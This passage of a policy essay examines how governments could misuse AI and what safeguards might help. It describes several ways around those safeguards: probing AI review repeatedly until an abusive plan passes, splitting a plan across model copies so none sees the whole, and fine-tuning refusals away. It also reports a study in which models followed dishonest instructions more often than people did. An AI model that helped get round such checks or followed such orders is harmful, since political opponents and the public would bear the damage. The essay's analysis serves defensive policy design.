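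Ordinary officials have kept more protection, at least for now. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, by an email that cited the president's constitutional powers. She alleges that the real reason was her perceived politics or her father, the former FBI director James Comey, a long-standing opponent of Trump. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, considered whether Congress may require good cause and a hearing before such a dismissal. Wagner (2026), in *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, reported that he ruled against the administration in October and wrote that its argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". But this is one trial judge's ruling, and Caputo notes that in 2026 the administration also created a category of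 career posts whose holders it can dismiss at will.

### Learning what passes review

A government may not need to dismiss anybody to get around safeguards on its AI. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that a later administration can use procedures built to make government AI accountable to learn how to abuse it without breaking those procedures.

Language models give uncertain answers, so an agency can't act on them directly. It adds thresholds, standard reasons and records that turn each proposed action into a pass or a flag for further review. Peterson calls the boundary between passes and flags the "alignment surface". Officials of the next government inherit it and can submit one version of a plan after another until something passes. If the system flagged a list of targets sorted by politics, an agency that wanted to fine the government's critics might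 try sorting by type of funding, then by funding and size together.

The paper turns this into a mathematical model with three stages. Institutions first set up safeguards. They then decide how widely to use AI review and how far to standardise it, under pressure to make administration cheaper. Finally a new executive takes over, which may be democratic or autocratic. In a simplified form, the chance that an autocratic one finds at least one plan that works is

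chance of success = 1 − (1 − *ρψ*)^(*MN*)

Here *ρ* is the chance that a single attempt passes review and would seriously weaken a check on the government, and *ψ* is the chance that it then stays in force long enough to matter. *N* is the number of decision points that use the review system, and *M* is the number of attempts officials can make at each.

Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *ψ* is 10%, so that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. With 5 decision points and 20 attempts at each, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. With 50 decision points, it is 63%. If more predictable review doubled *ρ*, the chance with 50 decision points would rise to 86%. With *ρ* still at 1%, cutting the attempts at each point from 20 to 2 would lower the chance from 63% to about 10%.

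Standardised review also does some good, because records make openly illegal acts easier to catch. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as standardisation increases, while the benefit to insiders who probe the system continues to grow. Past some point, more standardisation can therefore raise the total risk. Some invented figures illustrate the pattern:

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
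|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| High | 8% | 35% | 40% |

A later democratic government might repair only part of the damage, because agencies would by then depend on the system and rebuilding it would be expensive.

The model contains no data, and much of its conclusion follows from its assumptions. It treats decision points as independent, although a trick that works at one agency may well work at others. It also assumes that clearer rules don't close loopholes quickly enough to cancel the insiders' advantage, and Peterson concedes that the reversal could disappear if they did. Nobody has yet tested the paper's prediction that, after a change of government, contested decisions will pass review more often where AI procedures are widespread and standardised.

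The practical advice is still persuasive. Peterson wants governments to keep records, which on their own only help overseers. The danger comes from letting the same officials test a plan repeatedly and then carry it out. An agency should limit the number of attempts, have a separate body run the review, and make it possible to reverse a bad decision quickly. Logs of refused attempts would be especially useful to a court, because a list of critics that officials reworked eleven times is good evidence of their intent.

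### AI in place of the official who refuses

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, warns that full automation would remove the employees who refuse illegal orders or report them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes building a similar refusal into AI agents, especially those in government. An agent would serve the people it works for only within the law, and would refuse an order that broke core parts of constitutional or criminal law, whoever gave it. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their bosses but not to the law.

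Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. They also propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law already does with companies.

Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, directs Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. It describes Claude as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. But the constitution doesn't necessarily govern models built for specialised customers, and a security service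 would probably want such a model.

Whether models would refuse is uncertain. The closest available experiment concerns cheating for money. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues gave people and language models instructions, some of them plainly dishonest, and the models followed the dishonest ones far more often than the people did. Those models are now old, and a request to rig a tax report is very different from a request to cripple the opposition, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI will be at least as scrupulous as the clerk it replaces.

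Forethought adds that political abuse is hard for a model to recognise because much of it resembles legal work such as lobbying. A pattern may also appear only across many sessions. An agency could ask one copy of a model to list organisations by funding, another to look for accounting errors, and a third to draft the fines, without any copy seeing the whole plan. Forethought therefore wants staff to review logs afterwards, using information about each user's job, instead of relying on refusals alone.

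### Objections to law-following AI

The law may permit the abuse. Hungary's ban on Pride events let police identify marchers by their faces, so an AI that followed only that statute would have helped them do so. O'Keefe's version is stronger because it includes constitutional law, and a developer could add human rights treaties that the incumbent can't rewrite alone. Forethought proposes a further rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests, which would cover the fifty fines even if each was lawful. But somebody has to decide what counts as partisan, and a model that relies more on its own judgement of legitimacy has less legal basis for refusing.

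Whoever holds the model can also retrain it. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples), and Forethought acknowledges that any such process could produce a version that ignores its rules. Forethought proposes requiring several people's permission for access to unrestricted versions, or never creating them. Both remedies depend on who controls the model's files. A government has to persuade or coerce the supplier if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, but if the agency has the files, a small team could remove the refusals, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not resist retraining. Law-following training therefore offers little protection against an agency's leaders once they can retrain their own copy in private.

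The appeals court in Washington has accepted that, under American procurement law, refusals trained into Claude can make Anthropic a supply chain risk. That reasoning might extend to a model that refuses orders it classifies as illegal. An agency could then treat those refusals as a defect and buy from another supplier.

The third objection is that a machine that overrules elected officials is a danger. It might misread the law, or its developer might have given it political opinions. The danger is much smaller if the AI can only decline, because officials can still do the job by hand, ask a court, or find another lawful method. Anthropic's constitution also rules out sabotage and deception as forms of protest. But if nobody else can do the work, declining amounts to a veto. A government should therefore keep enough trained staff to carry out essential tasks, and a judge should be able to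 settle a disputed refusal within hours.

Forethought would go further and have AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. The systems would then partly replace human whistleblowers as well as people who refuse orders. Alerts carry more risk than refusal, since a false alarm could expose a secret operation. Sending the alert to a judge with a security clearance would be safer than sending it to the press.

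### Why removable safeguards may still help

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, and gives several reasons for adopting them anyway.

The paper argues that a government can't unilaterally change some safeguards, such as a supplier's terms of service. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this look optimistic. The government couldn't rewrite the contract, but it could punish the company and buy a model from a competitor.

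Forethought also expects other powerful people to defend safeguards that benefit them, particularly those a leader can't plausibly call a burden. The case of the inspectors general is discouraging, because giving thirty days' notice hardly burdens a president, yet Trump ignored the requirement and the Senate went on to consider his replacements. Section 702 is more encouraging, because lawmakers who distrusted Bill Pulte withheld a power. But those lawmakers only had to refuse a vote, whereas defenders of the inspectors general had to reverse something the president had already done.

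The strongest argument for safeguards that a government could remove is that they deter opportunism. Many leaders who would never plan to seize power might still abuse a system that was ready to use. If they first had to dismiss a board, retrain a model and find engineers willing to help, some would give up and others would run out of time before an election. A safeguard can have this effect without being permanent, as long as removing it takes effort, but a leader who is already determined may make that effort.

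Finally, Forethought makes a veil-of-ignorance argument that people who don't know who will hold power all have reason to limit it. This is a good argument for legislating early, ideally before an election whose result nobody can predict. But it will do little to persuade an incumbent who already controls the system and expects to keep it.

Safeguards that a government can remove are still worth having, mainly against careless, hesitant or opportunistic leaders. But they are a poor reason to grant an exemption that would otherwise be too dangerous, because the most dangerous leaders are the most likely to remove them.

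### Several suppliers, and AI for the other branches

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI can't spread through the whole force. Having several suppliers can also make refusals more or less reliable, depending on how an agency uses those suppliers.

Suppose each model agrees to an illegal request 10% of the time, independently of the others. If two models from different suppliers must both agree, the request succeeds 1% of the time. But if the agency can try five models and needs only one to agree, the request succeeds 41% of the time. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects political opponents only when more than one model must agree. Even then, the success rate would be higher than 1%, because companies train their models on similar data and the same trick may work on both.

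Giving general AI to the legislature, the courts and the opposition would make abuses easier to find, though it would not stop them directly. Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", far more than a congressional committee could examine closely by hand. Caputo argues that AI could let courts and Congress query large government records with little effort. Fisher also wants both branches to use AI to expand their oversight, with people still in charge, and thinks a democracy should be able to survive electing a would-be tyrant.

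Reading the records need not be expensive. If an agency ran 10,000 tasks a day and each log were 5,000 tokens long, the legislature's AI would read 50 million tokens a day, which would cost $50 at $1 per million tokens.

Courts could gain the most from AI, because they could use it to find the evidence that people alleging selective prosecution usually lack. A judge could have a court-controlled AI search the regulator's files for the 450 organisations that made the same accounting error and paid nothing, without giving the defendant those files.

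The AI is of little use without the agency's logs, though, so the law would have to give each branch access to both. The legislature and the courts should also run their systems on their own computers with their own budgets. If an executive agency hosted these systems, it could read the opposition's questions or cut off the service.

Access for opposition parties is harder to arrange, because every extra copy of a general AI is another that could be stolen. The legislature could host one system for all parties and keep each party's work private from the others. The opposition would still be weaker than the government, which controls the police and tax records. But if the government withdrew access, the opposition would know at once and could tell voters.
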